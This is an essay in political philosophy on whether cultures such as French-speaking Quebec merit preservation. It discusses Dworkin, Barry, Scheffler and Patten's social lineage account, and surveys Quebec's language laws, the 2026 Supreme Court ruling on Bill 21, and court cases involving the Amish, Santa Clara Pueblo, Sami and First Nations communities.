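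Ronald Dworkin's idea of achievement comes closest to showing that a culture counts for its own sake. Dworkin noticed that people think it a shame to let a species disappear, even one with no use or beauty, and compared the evolution of a species to the creation of a work of art. Producing another achievement of equal quality would not make up for losing one, just as a second great novel would not make up for losing *Middlemarch*. Heyd objects that evolution achieves nothing, because it has no purpose, and that respect for an achievement is really respect for the achiever. The first objection does not apply to cultures, which people did make, though seldom on purpose. The second suggests that a duty to preserve French in Quebec would be owed to the earlier generations who built schools and newspapers in it. The reason for the culture's survival would then be the interests of those generations,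 and remembering what they did might be enough to satisfy those interests.

### Cruel cultures and members who want to leave

Wienhues and colleagues mention the smallpox virus, which hardly anyone mourned, as an exception to the general agreement that human-caused extinctions are wrong. Cultures present the same problem, because some of what makes them different may be bad. Ancient Sparta added to the variety of Greece with its unique way of life, which included communal meals, a system of military training, and a huge enslaved population, the helots, who did the farming. If all variety were valuable, Sparta's cruelty would even have counted in its favour, because it helped make the city unusual.

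Defenders of final value have to say that only worthwhile differences count. This is easy when a culture can drop a bad practice and survive, as China did when it gave up binding girls' feet in the early twentieth century. It is harder with Sparta, where free Spartans could train all day only because helots worked the land. Liljedahl (2018), in *The Links and Chains of Culture*, proposes treating something as intrinsically valuable if a reasonable person would find it so, in order to rule out malicious things. This test gives the right answer about slavery, but it does so by choosing a judge who would reject it. Reasonable people could consider both Sparta's poetry and its helots and still disagree about whether the culture as a whole deserved to last.

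A culture's final value is weakest as a reason for keeping members who want to leave. Final value usually gives people a duty not to destroy something, and sometimes a duty to help look after it. A person who inherits a Vermeer should not slash it, and perhaps should lend it to a museum. Passing on a culture requires much more of people, because they can do it only by living in it and raising their children in it. Someone with a great talent for the violin is free to choose another career, even though the world loses some beautiful performances.

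Heyd similarly argues that people may let human creations such as languages and customs die, even if awe at nature's long history forbids us to interfere with nature. Réaume's reasons for not forcing a language on reluctant speakers also apply here. The burden would be too great, and some shared goods are worth having only if people join in willingly. Liljedahl considers whether members might owe their culture something out of gratitude, and notes that they could then have a duty to cherish even the parts they dislike. He bases their obligations on consent instead. A child has not consented, and parents who want an English school have in effect refused to.

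Final value could add something to the argument about Quebec when a child is too young to want anything. The girl in Laval would have a good life in either language, so her interests don't decide which school she should attend. One more French speaker helps, very slightly, to sustain a society that exists nowhere else, while one more English speaker makes no difference to a language with hundreds of millions of speakers across North America. If that French-speaking society has final value, this is a reason to prefer the French school, whatever the girl later comes to like. But she would contribute only a small part of the difference that many thousands of children would make together, and the government has to weigh that against her parents' wishes about how to bring her up.

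## Barry, Scheffler and Patten on cultural change and fair treatment, 2001–2014

Anyone who argues for keeping a culture alive needs some way to tell a culture that has changed from one that has ended. Kymlicka had distinguished a culture's existence from its character without explaining where one stops and the other begins. People who think cultures have final value have the same problem, because they must say what ought to last. After 2000, critics of minority rights doubted that anyone could say what makes a culture the same culture over time, and they thought the state owed its citizens only equal treatment as individuals. Alan Patten, a political theorist who taught at McGill University in Montreal before moving to Princeton, replied in detail.

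### Barry on equality, Appiah on ancestry

The British political philosopher Brian Barry argued in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that a culture is not the kind of thing that can have rights. A community that shares a language may have good claims on the state, but in his view those claims come from the legitimate interests of its members. Hartney had taken a similar position ten years earlier.

Barry thought a state treats its citizens fairly when it gives them the same rights, resources and opportunities, even if some get more use out of these than others. Every law burdens some people more than others. A speed limit bothers those who like to drive fast, and a law requiring motorcycle helmets is harder on Sikhs who wear turbans than on most riders. Barry wanted legislators to ask whether a rule has a good enough reason behind it. If it does, it should normally bind everyone, and if it doesn't,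 they should repeal it for everyone. On this view, people whose beliefs make equal rules burdensome are rather like people with expensive tastes, who cannot ask others to compensate them.

Barry and Appiah also suspected that talk of cultures covertly relied on an older idea, that common ancestry makes people one group. Members of any large group disagree about what to believe and how to live, and they share many of their beliefs and habits with outsiders, so common beliefs and habits cannot be what makes them one culture. Patten (2011) reports this suspicion in *Rethinking Culture*, citing Barry's book and Appiah's *The Ethics of Identity* (2005). If ancestry did define a culture, preserving the culture would mean preserving a line of descent, which few liberals would want a government to do. Appiah had already raised the issue with his island of hired French speakers.

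In the 2005 book, Appiah also questioned whether groups that demand recognition still have separate cultures. Immigrants to the United States bring their own languages and traditions, but American work, entertainment and marriages soon stop them from passing these on. Appiah speculated that Americans insist on their distinct identities partly because distinct cultures are vanishing. A woman in New Jersey may care a great deal about being Italian while living much as her neighbours do. The doubt applies less to French speakers in Quebec, who have their own schools, broadcasters and legislature.

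### Scheffler on surviving by changing

In *Immigration and the Significance of Culture*, first published in 2007, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler considered the idea that people have a right to preserve their culture. Immigrants cannot live in a new country just as they lived in the old one, and their arrival changes the country for everyone else. If immigrants and hosts both had a right to keep their cultures as they were, no country could honour both rights.

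Scheffler's deeper objection, which Waldron and Habermas had anticipated, is that cultures last by changing. No living culture has ever stayed the same, so a right to preserve one unchanged would be a right to something that has never happened. He also doubts that each person belongs to only one culture. In an example Patten borrows from him, someone might be culturally Western, American, Californian and northern Californian at once.

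Scheffler accepted that people value particular traditions, loyalties and ways of doing things, and that they have good reasons to continue them. But he thought ordinary liberal rights, with fair opportunities and a fair share of economic resources, already give people what they need to do so. He wanted informal accommodation for immigrants and no special cultural rights. A country's public political culture will put some pressure on newcomers to change, which he did not consider unjust in itself.

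This is a good argument against trying to keep a culture from changing, but *survivance* as Taylor described it never required that. Defenders of French in 1992 wanted French speakers to go on deciding what Quebec would become, and few wanted to bring back the Quebec of 1950. Individual freedoms may not be enough to let them do this, since French-speaking Quebecers carried out the Quiet Revolution largely through their provincial government. Even if Scheffler is right that cultures survive by changing, we still need to know which changes count as survival.

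### Who brings up the next generation

Patten thinks the critics have set defenders of minority cultures a dilemma. If defenders define a culture by its beliefs and customs, they misdescribe real groups and encourage governments to impose the approved version on members who reject it. If they stop defining cultures this way, they seem unable to say what they want to protect. Patten accepts that defining a culture by its beliefs and customs is hopeless, but tries to show that defenders can say what they want to protect without doing so.

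He first considers a suggestion he finds in Kymlicka, that a culture continues when its members choose the changes and ends when outsiders impose them. He rejects it because of a story by the ecologist John Terborgh. Misael, a member of the Machiguenga people of the Peruvian Amazon, was famous for his skill with a bow. He moved his family to Boca Manu, a river town with a mixed population, because its school was better than the missionaries' school at home. His skill was worth little there, and he took menial jobs. His children would grow up speaking Spanish among people who were mostly not Machiguenga, and might well marry them. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will disappear, even though its members chose every step.

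Terborgh thought the loss was that the children would no longer do things such as shoot with a bow or speak Machiguenga. Two critics answered that the Machiguenga had been changing for centuries through their dealings with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries and rubber companies. Patten argues instead that the loss was one of control over how the children grew up, which the Machiguenga had largely held in the village but no longer did in Boca Manu.

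On Patten's account, a culture continues as long as its existing members control the formation of newcomers. Newcomers are formed by their families, schools, workplaces, government, the media and language itself. Members control an institution if they hold most of the important positions in it, or if most of the people who take part already come from the group. By this test, French-speaking Quebec's culture continued through the Quiet Revolution, because the people who transformed it had grown up among French-speaking Quebecers and went on to run the institutions that formed the next generation.

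Patten then uses the same idea to define culture, in what he calls the social lineage account. People share a culture to the extent that they were shaped by a common set of institutions and practices, separate from those that shaped other people. Members can disagree about everything, as brothers and sisters often do after the same upbringing, and they can belong to several cultures. Ancestry doesn't matter, except in unusual places such as Iceland, where biological and social descent coincide. A girl from Bogotá who goes through Montreal's French schools joins the lineage of French-speaking Quebecers. Appiah's hired islanders would belong to it only if French-speaking Quebecers had shaped them.

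Many biologists define species in a similar way, as populations that breed apart from others, because no list of traits fits every member of a species and nothing else. The comparison is only about how to tell cultures apart, so it does not conflict with Habermas's objection to conserving cultures as if they were species.

Patten observes that French and French-Canadian culture in 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, but were by then two different cultures. They could not, therefore, both have been identical with the earlier one. So a culture can continue an earlier culture without being the same culture. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that a culture itself has an interest in surviving. If the French culture of 1600 had such an interest, France alone would seem to satisfy it today, and the assimilation of Quebec would at most deprive that culture of one of its two successors.

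On Patten's account, how well a culture is doing depends on whether its members' ways of forming newcomers are secure or breaking down. This does not show that cultures have interests, since a rumour also does well when many people repeat it, and rumours have no interests. Patten does not claim that cultures have interests. He says they matter because members may lose options if their culture declines, and because some members care about it for its own sake.

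### Control and language

In *What Makes Culture Special?*, a contribution to a symposium on Patten's book, the political theorist Anne Phillips questions his emphasis on control. If a culture exists because some people control how others grow up, protecting it strengthens their control, and the people with the most influence over an upbringing are not always those who should have it. Patten's definition of culture does not say that anyone has a right to this control, so he can leave the matter to his theory of justice. Still, anyone who wants to protect a culture as he defines it has to defend that kind of power.

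Surprisingly, a culture could also continue, by Patten's test, even if its members switched to another language. Suppose that French-speaking teachers, parents and ministers in Quebec decide, over sixty years and without outside pressure, to run the schools in English, then the newspapers, then the courts. At each stage, people raised by French-speaking Quebecers would control how the next generation was raised. The culture could therefore have continued throughout by Patten's test, even though it would have failed completely by the standard of *survivance*.

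He could reply that an English-speaking Quebec would soon share its films, employers and politicians with the rest of the continent, and so lose control over how its children grew up. That is probably true and explains why language is so important in practice. But this reply values French as a barrier, whereas Taylor's French Canadians wanted to keep the language itself and would not have exchanged it for another barrier that worked as well.

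### A fair chance, with no promise of success

*Equal Recognition* (2014) combines a longer version of this account with an argument about what a state owes to minorities. The argument starts from the claim that each individual should have a fair opportunity to pursue what he or she values, which for some people includes the success of their culture. It does not give cultures a right to continue. In *Equal Recognition: A Reply to Four Critics*, Patten (2015) says that such an opportunity is "not a guarantee of the success" of anyone's cultural or religious commitments.

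A state gives people this opportunity partly by being neutral between their commitments. Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which means that the state's policies accommodate different commitments equally, whatever happens to those commitments afterwards. If neutrality depended only on intentions, a government could adopt the symbols of the majority's religion just to make itself more popular and still count as neutral, though most people would call that favouritism. Defining neutrality by effects would make freedom of speech non-neutral, because it helps interesting creeds to spread and lets dull ones die out, but liberals do not regard that as unfair.

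This is also Patten's answer to Barry. Castiglione (2018), in *Beyond "basic liberal proceduralism"*, explains that Patten accepts the usual liberal guarantees of basic liberties, protection from discrimination, a social minimum and fair opportunities, but thinks they are incomplete. In his view, people are responsible for the cost of their tastes only if they choose under fair conditions. In Dworkin's auction, for example, someone has to divide the island into lots before the shipwreck survivors can bid. If the auctioneer offers only vast estates, a person who wants a small garden will do badly however fair the bidding is. Setting up a fair auction therefore requires some attention to what people want.

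The philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks this is too generous. He discusses an imaginary group who grow up under fair laws, take up a new religion that worships on Tuesdays, and then ask for Tuesdays off. Quong would hold them responsible for a preference they formed in fair conditions. Patten replies that fairness should be judged by the conditions when people make their claim. Nobody would tell Muslims in a newly established Christian state that their faith was an expensive taste, even if they had acquired it while the state was still neutral. In his view, the Tuesday worshippers may ask for the public timetable to be adjusted for them, as markets adjust to new customers, but only in proportion to their numbers.

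### Big and Small

A government has to use some language, so Patten's default position in *Political Theory and Language Policy* (2001) is that each established language should have equal recognition in public services and public business. To treat speakers of different languages equally, the government should spend the same amount per head on services in each language. Where this will not pay for everything in the smaller language, he accepts limits, such as offering basic health care in it but not every specialist.

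An example with invented numbers shows how a language can decline under these terms. It borrows the names Big and Small, which Patten gives to two unequal cultures in an earlier paper, *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Case for Supporting National Cultures*, and uses them for two languages. Suppose 900,000 people in a country speak Big and 100,000 speak Small, and the government spends $1,000 a year per speaker on services in each language. For each language, $20 million of this covers costs that don't depend on the number of speakers, such as writing textbooks and training teachers. That leaves about $978 for each Big speaker and $800 for each Small speaker.

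Now suppose that everyone marries and every couple has two children. Of the Small speakers, 80,000 marry one another and raise 80,000 children in Small. The other 20,000 marry Big speakers and have 40,000 children. If half of these children were raised mainly in Small, the language would still have 100,000 speakers. But Big offers more jobs and more people to talk to, so only a quarter are raised mainly in Small. The next generation has 90,000 Small speakers. If nothing else changes, the language loses a tenth of its speakers each generation.

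| Generation | Speakers of Small | Public spending on Small | Left per head after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | $100.0 million | $800 |
| First | 90,000 | $90.0 million | $778 |
| Second | 81,000 | $81.0 million | $753 |
| Third | 72,900 | $72.9 million | $726 |
| Fourth | 65,610 | $65.6 million | $695 |
| Fifth | 59,049 | $59.0 million | $661 |

The government has never spent less per head on Small than on Big, and nobody has forced a family to switch languages. In reality the decline would probably speed up, because Small speakers would find fewer partners who shared their language, and their services would get steadily worse.

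The government could instead promise services of equal quality. To leave Small speakers with the same $978, it would have to spend about $1,180 per person on them at the start and about $1,320 by the fifth generation. This would remove one reason for giving up Small, but couples who choose Big for their children's job prospects would still choose it.

Patten doesn't think this kind of decline is unjust in itself. When he was writing, fewer than one in a hundred people in Wales spoke only Welsh, so most Welsh speakers could turn to English for what they couldn't get in Welsh. He also compares languages with religions. If a state treats all churches equally and one loses its congregation, the last members may be heartbroken, but the state has no duty to rescue that church. He makes an exception for a change so fast and deep that it strands people who speak only the declining language. The government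 may then favour that language, for much the same reason that Kymlicka would protect the French of the woman in Rimouski.

### Whether a fair chance would satisfy Taylor

Citing Taylor, Patten describes minorities who want their group to flourish into the indefinite future, and he counts this wish among the interests that public recognition serves. But he gives it the same standing as any other goal that people consider very important. A French speaker who hopes that people in Quebec will still speak French in 2200 and a neighbour who hopes that her grandchildren will grow up in English both have a claim to fair treatment in pursuing those hopes.

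Taylor had rejected this kind of even-handedness. Andrew Lister, another of Patten's critics, asks what Patten would say to a perfectionist, someone who thinks the state should promote valuable ways of life as well as let people pursue whatever they value. Patten answers that such a state is unfair to people who persist in the disfavoured way of life, because it leaves them with fewer resources and opportunities. This is close to the complaint of the eight families in the *Gosselin* case. Taylor could reply that some unfairness of this kind is tolerable as long as fundamental rights are safe, and Patten's answer does not refute this.

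Equal recognition has a practical limit in Quebec as well. French is already the main language of the province's public services, and the strongest pull towards English comes from North American employers and film studios that the province does not control. Equal provincial spending cannot offset that pull. Patten knew that many French speakers therefore considered official bilingualism too weak and wanted some restrictions on English. In his 2001 article, however, he discusses the languages in which governments offer services and sets aside whether they may restrict a person's choice among those languages. His defence of equal recognition therefore cannot by itself justify the school rule.

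Patten's treatment of immigrants brings him closer to Taylor than he may want to be. No state can have an unlimited number of official languages, so Patten thinks a host society may ask immigrants to give up claims to official status for their languages. Catherine Lu objected that immigrants' children never agreed to this. Patten concedes that if immigrants' grandchildren were strongly attached to the old language, their claims would in principle count as much as those of an established minority. But he expects few of them to have that attachment, because a successful liberal state will normally have integrated them into one of its main cultures. The schools will have helped form the preferences that make the arrangement acceptable, as they would for the girl in Laval.

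Patten and Taylor differ most about future generations. Patten judges fairness by the claims people have when they make them, so the fifth generation of Small speakers is entitled to a share for 59,049 people, and if nobody in 2400 speaks Small or wants to revive it, nobody then has a complaint. This seems the right way to divide a budget among existing people. But Taylor's French Canadians wanted to ensure that there would be people in 2400 to make a claim, so a fair chance of survival is enough for them only if they are prepared to accept that their culture may not survive.

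## Survival written into law: Quebec and other cases, 1972–2026

Since 1977, Quebec's legislators have regulated the language of schools, workplaces and shop signs to ensure that French survives, not just to give it a fair chance. Judges have reviewed much of this legislation. Elsewhere, governments and small communities have restricted what individuals may do so that a way of life would last. These cases help test Taylor's claim that a society can pursue survival without infringing fundamental rights, and Habermas's claim that a state can guarantee survival only by taking away members' freedom to reject their heritage.

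### Immigrants' children and the school rule

In the 1960s most immigrants to Montreal sent their children to English schools, and many French speakers feared that the city would gradually become English-speaking. A 1969 law confirmed that parents could choose either language. In 1974 a new law reserved English schools for children who already knew English, so officials had to test five- and six-year-olds. In 1977 the Charter of the French Language replaced the tests with a requirement that a parent had gone to an English school in Quebec. In 1984 the Supreme Court of Canada held that this requirement violated the schooling rights in the Charter of Rights, so families with English schooling in other provinces now qualify too.

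According to Quebec's education ministry, about 15 percent of pupils whose mother tongue was neither French nor English were in French schools in 1971, and about 20 percent were just before the 1977 law. The share reached roughly 80 percent by the mid-1990s and has been close to 90 percent since the mid-2010s. Most of these pupils come from immigrant families. The law let children already in English schools stay there and their younger siblings join them, which is consistent with the gradual rise in French enrolment as new families arrived. The law must explain most of this change, since it closed off the English schools that most of these families had been choosing.

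The effect on French-speaking families was much smaller. Before 1977 they could choose, and only about one French-speaking child in fifty went to an English school. The law changed Quebec's schools mainly by redirecting immigrants, and at the time it could probably have done so without restricting parents like those in the *Gosselin* case. Demand for English schooling may be higher now, because more French-speaking parents know English and value it for their children's careers. But to justify the restriction by the danger to French, a government would need evidence of what these parents would do today, which the old enrolment figures do not provide.

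### French at home and at work

The figures for adult life are harder to interpret. According to Statistics Canada's censuses, about 81 percent of people in Quebec spoke mainly French at home in 1971 and about 83 percent in 2001. The share fell to 79.0 percent in 2016 and 77.5 percent in 2021, the latest census with published results on language. The share speaking mainly English fell from nearly 15 percent in 1971 to just over 10 percent in 2021, with almost all of the drop before 2001. The recent decline of French at home therefore reflects the growth of languages such as Arabic and Spanish more than a shift to English. The census questions have changed over the years, so small differences are weak evidence of real change.

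About 80 percent of workers in Quebec used mainly French at work in 2021. The 1977 law targeted language at work directly by giving employees a right to work in French and requiring companies with at least 50 employees to show that French was their normal working language. But the census did not include a question about language at work until 2001, so it has no data from before the law.

Several other changes took place in Quebec at about the same time as the 1977 language law. Between 1976 and 1981, the province lost over 100,000 more English speakers to other provinces than it gained from them, which raised the French-speaking share of the population without adding any French speakers. Some left because of the language law, others because the province had elected a party that wanted independence or because Toronto had better jobs. From 1978 Quebec also gained more power to select its own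 immigrants, and it favoured people who knew French. French speakers had also become better educated and taken over much of the province's business and administration, a change that began well before 1977.

The languages immigrants adopt at home show how hard it is to separate these causes. Among people whose mother tongue was neither French nor English but who had come to speak mainly one of the two at home, the share speaking French rose from just over a quarter in 1971 to just over half in 2016. French schools probably contributed to this rise, as did immigration from Haiti and North Africa, since many of these immigrants already knew French when they arrived.

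The home figures also don't measure everything that defenders of French care about. A woman from Bogotá who speaks Spanish to her children and French to everyone else counts against French in those figures, yet she helps keep it the common language. In 2021 almost 94 percent of people in Quebec could hold a conversation in French. A government can also improve the home figures without persuading anyone to speak French. Global News' *Quebec premier-designate Paul St-Pierre Plamondon to be sworn in and unveil cabinet* (2026) reports that the Parti Québécois, which favours independence, won 59 seats in the October 2026 election, five short of a majority. The Canadian Press' *Quebec premier promises in speech to cut immigration, defend province against Ottawa* (2026) describes the new premier's promise to admit fewer immigrants. If he keeps it, French could gain a larger share of homes while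 the number of French speakers stays the same or falls.

For Habermas, the important question is whether people who went through French schools can still turn away from French. Pupils study English from the first year of primary school, and in 2021 about 46 percent of people in Quebec could speak both French and English, far more than in any other province. This suggests that the state has not kept them from knowing an alternative. It is also a reason to doubt that the law guarantees the survival of French, since the school rule does not stop bilingual adults from speaking English to their children at home.

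### Shop signs and the notwithstanding clause

The 1977 law allowed only French on most commercial signs. In *Ford v. Quebec*, several shopkeepers challenged this rule. One of them, Valerie Ford, had a wool shop in the Montreal suburbs with a sign that used both *laine* and *wool*. The Supreme Court judges accepted that protecting French was a serious and legitimate aim, because birth rates among French speakers had fallen, immigrants had tended to adopt English, and English dominated the upper levels of business. But they found that the government had not shown that it needed to ban other languages to protect French. They suggested that it could instead require French to be markedly more prominent.

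Premier Robert Bourassa responded within days by using the notwithstanding clause. This clause, section 33 of the Charter of Rights, lets a legislature declare that a law will operate despite some Charter rights. The declaration lapses after five years unless legislators renew it. Bourassa's new law kept outdoor signs in French only, but let shops use other languages indoors if French was more prominent.

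Gordon McIntyre, an undertaker in the small town of Huntingdon, then complained about the ban to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, a body of experts that hears complaints under an international treaty on civil and political rights. In 1993 the committee found that Canada had violated the freedom of expression of McIntyre and two other English speakers. Its members thought a government could choose an official language but could not forbid people to use another one outside public life. They did not think French speakers needed such a ban to protect their position in Canada. Quebec's legislature changed the law that year and adopted the solution the judges had proposed in *Ford*. That solution still applies.

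This episode supports Taylor's claim fairly well. Quebec kept its aim and gave up a restriction it had not shown to be necessary, and Montreal's shopping streets remained mostly French. However, the legislature first overrode the judges, and it is uncertain how soon it would have relented without criticism from abroad and the need to renew the override. Whether Quebec reconciled survival with fundamental rights between 1988 and 1993 depends on whether a wool shop's sign counts as free speech, as the judges and the committee held, or as one of the lesser privileges in Taylor's ranking.

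### The 2022 law and a constitution that failed

In 2022 Quebec's legislature strengthened the language law and applied the notwithstanding clause to all of it without waiting for a court ruling. The new law extended the workplace rules to companies with 25 to 49 employees. It required public bodies, with exceptions for matters such as health and safety, to communicate with immigrants only in French after their first six months in Quebec. It also limited English-language colleges to 17.5 percent of the province's college students.

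The limit on places in English colleges is the clearest case for Habermas in Quebec's record. Students usually start college at about seventeen, and until 2022 those from French schools could choose an English college on the same terms as everyone else. The law now gives priority to students who have a right to English schooling, so the limit falls mainly on those from French schools. Unlike a child starting school, a seventeen-year-old may well have plans about which language to live in, and the government made plans to live in English harder to carry out because it thought too many students had them. If the purpose is to guarantee a result, the same reasoning would later apply to universities. The restriction is still mild, since English colleges continue to admit some students from French schools, and all of them may apply to an English university or leave the province.

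François Legault's government next proposed a written constitution for Quebec, in a bill that Justice Minister Simon Jolin-Barrette tabled in October 2025. The bill affirmed the collective rights of the Quebec nation alongside individual rights. It would also have let the legislature designate a law as protecting the nation, which would have barred many public bodies from using public money to challenge that law in court. Someone like Valerie Ford could still have sued, but a school board could have lost the means to do so.

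The chiefs of the Assembly of First Nations Quebec-Labrador rejected the bill. They objected that the government had written it without them and that it asserted one nation's authority over land where their own peoples had never given up the right to govern themselves. Habermas had predicted that a more independent Quebec would face minorities with claims like its own. If a nation has a right to survive because it is a nation, the Innu and the Mohawk have that right too, and the bill contained no good reason to put Quebec's right above theirs.

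The bill never became law. L'Écho de Laval's *Jolin-Barrette fait une croix sur sa constitution* (2026) reports that the minister abandoned it on 11 June 2026 because the Liberals and the left-wing party Québec solidaire were blocking it in committee, where many of its articles had yet to be adopted. According to 98.5's *Le projet de constitution de la CAQ meurt dans l'œuf* (2026), he had failed to persuade the opposition parties to let it pass before the session ended. An election followed in October, and bills do not carry over from one legislature to the next.

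### The ruling on religious symbols

On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on another law that Quebec had protected with the notwithstanding clause. The law, passed in 2019 and usually called Bill 21, concerns secularism rather than language, and bars public officials in positions of authority, such as police officers and public-school teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work. Its supporters see it as part of what makes Quebec a distinct society. Taylor opposed it during legislative hearings in 2019, though he had signed a 2008 report recommending a narrower ban for officials such as judges and police officers.

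In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), the Supreme Court of Canada left most of Quebec's secularism law in force. Six of the seven judges held that the legislature had validly used the notwithstanding clause, section 33. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Richard Wagner's reasoning that section 33 leaves the merits of an override to legislatures. Legislatures do not have to show an important aim or wait for a court to rule against them before using the clause.

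All seven judges agreed on one exception, the law's ban on face coverings for members of Quebec's legislature. They held that it violated the right to stand for election, which the notwithstanding clause does not cover. They disagreed on most other questions. Three would have struck down the central provisions because section 28 of the Charter of Rights guarantees its rights equally to men and women, and many of the people affected are Muslim women who wear headscarves. The other four thought section 28 could not block the use of the notwithstanding clause. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, thinks the majority misread the history. An early draft made section 28 subject to the clause, but women's organisations successfully lobbied to remove those words.

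The judges also disagreed about whether a court may declare that a law violates rights when it has no power to stop the law from operating. Justices Karakatsanis, Kasirer and O'Bonsawin would have declared that the ban on religious symbols unjustifiably infringes freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality. Justice Martin thought courts could make such declarations but saw no need for one here, because she would have struck down the provisions. CBA National and Macfarlane count these four justices as a majority for this power. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that this settles the matter, because the judgment lists the three who would have made a declaration as dissenting on that point. In March 2027, nine judges instead of seven will hear a case from Saskatchewan that depends mostly on this question.

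The possible declarations have little force without political support, as reactions to them show. Two of the judges wrote that the ban treats visible religious minorities as less worthy of taking a full part in Quebec society. The campaign group Rassemblement pour la laïcité, in *Jugement de la Cour suprême sur la Loi 21* (2026), dismissed such statements as personal opinions with no legal effect. Rovinsky (2026), in *The Charter's Missing Safeguard*, argues that the politicians who accepted the notwithstanding clause in 1982 expected voters to restrain its use, and that this restraint fails when most voters approve of restricting a minority. Hébert-Bernier (2026), in *Élections : qui protégera les droits et libertés de la personne?*, makes the related complaint that Quebec's opposition parties helped the last government weaken protections for minorities.

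The ruling matters for language because the 2022 law relies on the same clause. In *Ford* the government lost because it could not show that banning English signs was necessary. When legislators invoke the clause, they can keep a law in force without showing that it is necessary, and a student or shopkeeper who objects can at best hope for a declaration.

It also shows that Canada's constitution does not enforce the limits Taylor had in mind. Section 33 lets legislatures override the sections on religion, speech, life, liberty, due process and equality, but not the right to vote or minority-language schooling rights. The sections they can override include nearly every right that Taylor thought a survival policy must never infringe. English speakers' schools in Quebec are therefore safer from the legislature than a Muslim teacher's freedom of religion. A society could still choose to respect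 Taylor's limits, and he claims only that it can pursue survival while protecting these rights, not that politicians will always do both. But anyone who relies on his distinction to reassure minorities should admit that Canadian courts cannot hold a legislature to it once the legislature invokes section 33.

### Communities that restrict their own members

Quebec has millions of French speakers and its own legislature. In a community of a few thousand people or fewer, a handful of departures or marriages to outsiders can matter much more, and the restrictions the community wants are often more personal.

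In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court exempted three Amish fathers from a state law that required children to go to school until they were sixteen. A local court had fined Jonas Yoder and the two others five dollars each for keeping their fourteen- and fifteen-year-old children at home after the eighth grade. The Amish farm without much modern technology and try to live apart from the wider society, and an expert witness said that compulsory high school could destroy their communities. The judges reasoned that living in such a community was part of the Amish religion, so a law that threatened the community also burdened its members' freedom of religion. They added that the Amish trained their teenagers for farm and household work, and that one or two more years of school would do little for the state's interest in self-sufficient citizens.

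Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the ruling treated the case as a dispute between parents and the state. He agreed with the result for Frieda Yoder's father because she had testified that she shared her family's religious objection to high school, but nobody had asked the other two children for their views. Douglas pointed out that one of them might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and that leaving school at fourteen could permanently close off those careers. The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that nobody had shown the children disagreed.

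The Amish have flourished since then. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that about 400,000 Amish live in North America, that their number doubles roughly every twenty years, and that at least 85 percent of their children join the church as adults. This counts against Habermas if he meant that protected traditions lose their vitality. He could reply that the government guaranteed nothing, since it only stopped enforcing a law, and that young Amish people decide for themselves whether to be baptized. But a nineteen-year-old with eight years of schooling decides under heavy pressure, and she has few qualifications for living anywhere else if she refuses. The high baptism rate therefore doesn't show how many would choose the church if they had Douglas's alternatives.

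*Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) concerned who could belong to an Indigenous community in New Mexico. A 1939 rule gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member, had married a Navajo man. Their children grew up in the pueblo and spoke its language, Tewa, but could not vote there or inherit their mother's home. The trial judge upheld the rule, partly because he thought control over membership was basic to the tribe's survival as a cultural and economic entity. An appeals court disagreed. The Supreme Court then held that federal courts had no power to hear this kind of claim against a tribe. Congress had given tribal members a list of civil rights in 1968 but had also wanted to protect tribal self-government, and the justices inferred that it meant to leave most disputes over those rights to the tribes'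 own institutions.

Martinez therefore lost on the question of who had the authority to decide, and the Supreme Court never found that the membership rule was fair. In 2012 members of the pueblo voted in favour of opening membership to the children of women like her. Habermas could cite this as a community revising its own heritage, though it came more than thirty years after her case, when her children had already lived much of their lives without membership.

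Sandra Lovelace had more success with a similar complaint. She was a Maliseet woman who grew up on the Tobique reserve in New Brunswick. Under Canada's Indian Act, a woman who married a man without Indian status lost her own, while a man who married a woman without status kept his and passed it to her. Lovelace lost her status when she married in 1970, and after her divorce she had no legal right to live on the reserve again. In *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee relied on Article 27 of the treaty it applies, which protects the right of people who belong to minorities to enjoy their culture with other members of their group. The committee accepted that a government may restrict who lives on a reserve in order to preserve a people's identity. But it found that excluding a woman who had grown up there, and whose marriage had ended, was neither reasonable nor necessary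 for that purpose. Parliament changed the law in 1985 so that women in her position could regain their status.

Lovelace's case shows that a rule meant to protect a culture can damage it, because the women who had to leave might otherwise have passed on its language and customs. The case does not show what her own people would have chosen, since the Indian Act came from Parliament in Ottawa.

The committee was less sympathetic to Ivan Kitok, a Sami man in northern Sweden whose family had kept reindeer for more than a century. Swedish law reserved reindeer herding for members of Sami villages, which manage grazing land in common. A Sami who worked in another occupation for three years could lose his membership, and the village could refuse to take him back. Kitok had lost his membership this way. In *Kitok v. Sweden* (1988), the committee held that such a restriction had to be "necessary for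 the continued viability and welfare of the minority as a whole". It had serious doubts about a law that ignored his ancestry and continuing ties to Sami life, but found no violation, because grazing land was limited and the village still allowed him to keep some reindeer, hunt and fish, though not as a right.

Two Canadian cases concern rules that First Nations made for themselves. Kahnawà:ke is a Mohawk community near Montreal that has little land and has lost land repeatedly. From 1981 its leaders refused residence to members who married non-Indigenous people, and a local law of 2003 continued the policy, which residents called "marry out, stay out". Waneek Horn-Miller, a former captain of Canada's water polo team, was among those who received letters telling them to leave. In 2018 a Quebec Superior Court judge ruled for her and other members. He held that the policy discriminated on the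 basis of family status, and he was not persuaded that the community needed it to protect its land and culture. Some residents had argued that outside courts should not decide such matters for Mohawks.

*Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024) had the opposite result. Cindy Dickson belongs to a self-governing First Nation whose main community, Old Crow, is in the far north of the Yukon. She lived about 800 kilometres south, in Whitehorse, partly because her son needed medical care that was unavailable in Old Crow. She wanted to stand for the nation's council, but its constitution required councillors to live on its land. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Charter of Rights applied to the First Nation and that the rule treated her unequally. But section 25 of the Charter prevents individual rights from being used to cut back the rights of Indigenous peoples.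 The majority upheld the residence rule under this section because the rule protected what they called Indigenous difference, in this case the connection between the nation's leaders and its land. Two judges agreed that the Charter applied but would have struck down the rule.

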